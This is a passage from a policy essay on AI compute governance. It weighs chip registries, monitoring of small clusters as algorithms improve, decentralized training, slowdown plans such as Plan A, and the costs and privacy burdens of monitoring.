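Many of the 140 largest sites do ordinary business computing, so the AI campuses among them probably number in the dozens. Nobody has counted the small owners of AI chips, but known figures limit how many there could be. Smaller companies and unknown owners hold about 3.4 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, enough to fill roughly 210,000 clusters of 16 chips or 425,000 eight-chip servers. The true numbers must be far lower, because some of these owners hold thousands of chips. Hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest clouds) own most of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

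The number of people affected is only one measure of intrusiveness. Asking 200,000 owners for serial numbers could be less intrusive than letting foreign inspectors read the activity logs of ten cloud companies, whose chips process other people's private data.

### How better algorithms push monitoring downward

Suppose a dangerous model takes C FLOP to train today, better algorithms divide that amount by a each year, and the largest unmonitored site can perform c FLOP in 100 days. The site can train such a model after t years:

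t = ln(C/c) / ln a

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. The table assumes that *C* is 10^26 FLOP as an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

| Largest unmonitored site | FLOP in 100 days | Years if a = 3 | Years if a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 H100s | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 H100s | 3.4 × 10^23 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
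| 16 H100s | 5.5 × 10^22 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| One gaming card with a tenth of an H100's speed | 3.4 × 10^20 | 11.5 | 3.1 |

A gaming card's small memory would probably delay the last of these dates. None of the dates depends on low-communication training, because each assumes a site working alone. Linking ten equal sites, after allowing for the efficiency loss Epoch AI estimates, would bring a date forward by about 1.7 years at the slower rate of progress and about five months at the faster rate. Over a decade, algorithmic progress therefore matters much more than spreading a run across sites.

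A government could keep monitoring from becoming more intrusive for chip owners by slowing research on algorithms, but this would intrude on researchers instead. Barnett thinks some research restrictions would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Officials could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. This might be manageable while few people can advance the field, but it would be much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

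A government would also suddenly have to start monitoring small clusters if somebody trained a dangerous model and its weights leaked, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett points out that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and that nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Strict control of a few large sites today could therefore prevent much more intrusive control later, if it stopped anyone from training such a model.

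### Can governments afford to wait?

Some researchers think the problem is not yet pressing. Many monitoring proposals depend on decentralized runs staying far behind the frontier, as Epoch AI notes, and so far they have. While that lasts, monitoring the few companies that can train a frontier model is enough to follow the frontier, and rules for small owners would burden them for little benefit.

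*The Closing Window*, Barnett's August 2026 paper, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. It lists 15 developments that could cause this and rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, much more efficient new kinds of AI, and the creation, release or autonomous spread of dangerous models. It rates distributed training as difficult to reverse. Because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, Barnett wants governments to act early by locating existing chips, requiring location checks on new ones, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power from cloud providers instead of buying chips.

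Long development times support part of this argument. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as secure counters on chips, are also the least mature. They could take years to develop and deploy, while the concentration of chip manufacturing that makes them practical may be declining. If work on them waited until a hidden training run was a realistic danger, it would then start too late.

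But uncertainty about the point of no return can't determine how much monitoring is enough, because the same reasoning would favor more monitoring at every level. This uncertainty is a better reason for cheap preparations with long lead times, such as research on secure chips, than for restrictions on what a small company can buy now.

### What slowdown plans assume about hidden chips

The most detailed recent plan for a verified slowdown is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders while capabilities rise slowly.

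*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, reports that the two governments would track 98.5% of chips and would have about ten years before untrackable computing becomes a serious option. If the untracked 1.5% came from today's stock, it would be about 300,000 chips, enough for ten simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Even if 99.9% were tracked, the remaining 20,000 chips could perform 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is 70 times the limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, so tracking 99.9% of chips couldn't enforce that limit against someone who controlled all the rest.

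Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips because it lets declared developers keep improving. Those developers would have about 65 times as much computing power as all the hidden sites combined, so a secret project would probably fall behind. This advantage would shrink if someone discovered an algorithm that needed little compute, and public research would let the secret project use it immediately.

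A critic raised this problem in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan and called for limits on publication. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to a stricter version if it had political support and its drawbacks could be reduced. Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't stop the two governments from running an efficient algorithm themselves. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, and its tolerance for hidden chips depends on succeeding.

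The plan makes a similar assumption about ordinary devices. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander (2026) defends it by citing the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. He argues that even the Chinese government couldn't organize that secretly. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, the same model would need only about 0.1% of today's devices after four years, though that would still be millions of machines.

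If consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would limit its production through tradable permits, redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI, or both. At current growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s. Owners wouldn't need a license or have to give up their devices. Plan A starts with specialized chips but already provides for regulating what households can buy.

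Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, have since proposed a less intrusive plan that relies on companies' own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that each company log all its computing and publish how much goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think better audits could limit the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. The plan would affect only a few companies at first, and a hidden site run by somebody else would not appear in those companies' records.

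*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that monitoring declared data centers appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. But the tools aren't ready yet. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, expects that if governments agreed to a pause now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Better tools would let the data centers serve customers again, so more advanced monitoring could make a treaty less burdensome in this respect.

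All such agreements also require rival governments to admit inspectors. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes the political change it needs. Governments that fear the same danger can still disagree about who keeps the technological lead and who may inspect military sites.

Nuclear testing offers a discouraging precedent. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban could be summed up by the number of on-site inspections each proposed per year. The Americans asked for seven and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal. An AI agreement could likewise end up covering only the large sites that each side can see from outside.

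### Ball's and Mueller's objections

Shortly after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds can't last. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small companies every year, and regulators have to raise it to spare them. But developers also learn to do more with less compute, so a higher threshold exempts capable models. Ball puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights and notes that 18 months after it launched, models with 8 billion weights matched it on key benchmarks.

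With decentralized training, a rule that makes data centers identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute also gives evaders "precise instructions" for dividing their work.

Epoch AI's projections support half of Ball's dilemma, since they show that a fixed training threshold will either cover many models or have to rise. How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. Ball accepts thresholds as a rough way to pick out the models that the largest companies will train over the next couple of years. SB 53's revenue test spares small companies the law's heaviest duties, but it wouldn't catch a secret group. No fixed threshold can keep both the burden and the danger low. Supporters of a ban would lower the threshold as algorithms improved and accept the burden on small companies.

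Milton Mueller objects more broadly that governing AI would require total control over distributed computing. This overstates what the first three regimes in the table need, because AI chips are distinct products made in a handful of factories, but it is much closer to the truth for a regime that reaches households. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, monitoring would have to reach households in little more than a decade, so Mueller's argument is much stronger against a permanent regime than against one meant to gain a few years.

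Ball also warns that, as in the "War on Drugs", trying to control AI could drive its development underground and leave governments with less control. He would rather governments prepare institutions for a world in which they can't control AI. Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, uses drugs to argue the opposite. The United States registers and inspects the factories and pharmacies that handle controlled medicines such as Xanax. Doctors and patients find the paperwork irritating, but the system hasn't produced a surveillance state.

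Chip factories and cloud companies are few, rich and easy to find, so monitoring them would be like regulating drug manufacturers. Monitoring thousands of small chip owners would be more like policing drug users, especially if a secret training run became valuable enough to attract professional smugglers.

### Decentralized training as a check on power

Supporters of decentralized training see the difficulty of controlling it as an advantage. Nous Research argues that when only large corporations can afford to train advanced models, those models will almost inevitably follow one closed organization's idea of alignment. TAO Daily's *The State of Decentralized AI Training* reports that Pluralis wants the people who build a model to share its ownership. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the people who run today's leading companies may be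 thoughtful, but democracy doesn't rely on the good intentions of whoever holds power.

*For the U.S. to maintain tech supremacy, it must embrace decentralization* (2025), by the investor Jake Brukhman, presents the technology as a way to take power from the largest technology companies. In June 2026 he warned that without public AI on decentralized networks, AI could fall under censorship and unilateral state control, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CoinFund Founder Warns of AI Centralization, Backs Decentralized Models*. Brukhman has a financial interest in this view because his venture firm, CoinFund, co-led a $7.6 million investment in Pluralis.

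Alexander cites the US government's temporary ban that month on Anthropic's model Claude Fable, imposed over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism. A model that thousands of people had copied would have been nearly impossible to withdraw. But the government let Fable return only after Anthropic promised additional safeguards, and Alexander points out that nobody can enforce such safeguards on a model with public weights. Decentralization makes both censorship and legitimate bans harder to enforce, so its value depends on how dangerous the model is.

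*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) also describes decentralized networks as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than the United States or China. Frontier runs have recently grown faster than decentralized ones, which contradicts this claim. But Brukhman's case for decentralized networks doesn't depend on their winning, because a public model two or three years behind can still serve people who have been cut off from a better one.

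Existing networks have not spread power as widely as their promoters suggest. A single investor could affect the funding of Covenant AI's projects, and Pluralis apparently supplied most of the computing power for its largest full-length run. Participants gain real influence only if they can choose the training data, decide how to release the model or continue without the organizers.

Decentralized training has other benefits that don't depend on politics. Kryś and colleagues mention access to more data without a loss of privacy. For example, a hospital could train a replica on its own patient records and send out only the changes in the weights. Ball writes that most universities have at most a few hundred chips, shared among all their faculty, and could pool them with other universities for larger experiments.

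### Are the costs worth bearing?

Monitoring can work and still not be worth its cost. A simple comparison separates the two questions. Let p be the probability that a hidden run would cause a disaster, L the harm it would do, r the share of that risk that monitoring removes and K the cost of monitoring. Monitoring is worthwhile if:

p × r × L > K

Barnett and the AI Futures Project think p and L are very high. Ball and Mueller mainly doubt r. Supporters of decentralization count the concentration of power as part of K. Better evidence about detection can settle only part of the dispute, because people who agree on r may still disagree about the other terms.

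Alexander considers K small. Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by perhaps a few percent and move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile in government regulation. The regulation estimate is a guess, and an expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th percentile. Alexander adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to vet their customers and have outside laboratories test their chips, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. He knows of no critic of Plan A who objected to those requirements.

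Registration and inspections are comparable to ordinary regulation, but Plan A's most unusual requirement is not. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, whereas pharmacies don't have to give a foreign government the power to close them. For countries that depend on American or Chinese chips, that power could be a much larger burden than the paperwork.

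A registry of AI chips would intrude little on privacy because it would record company purchases, not what anyone computes. Inspecting workloads would be more intrusive, but mostly at companies that already hold their customers' data. Monitoring household devices or internet traffic would affect almost everyone, and it would work poorly against the states most able to hide a training run. On present evidence, such broad monitoring is hard to justify, even for someone who takes the danger seriously.

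Research would suffer in more specific ways. The regime in Barnett's paper would restrict work on distributed training, which universities could otherwise use to share their chips. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, and projects like Covenant-72B could hardly continue in their present form. The plan would instead make companies publish their algorithms, but turning those into a comparable model would take a great deal of computing power. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, though he suspects companies may stop giving away such expensive models anyway.

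How monitoring affects competition depends on its design. Steering small buyers toward cloud services keeps chips easy to track but gives more control to the hyperscalers that already own most of them. Plan A tries to offset this by sharing compute and research. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the rules that spread power. A law that made the ban conditional on those rules would reduce this risk, although a later government could still repeal them.
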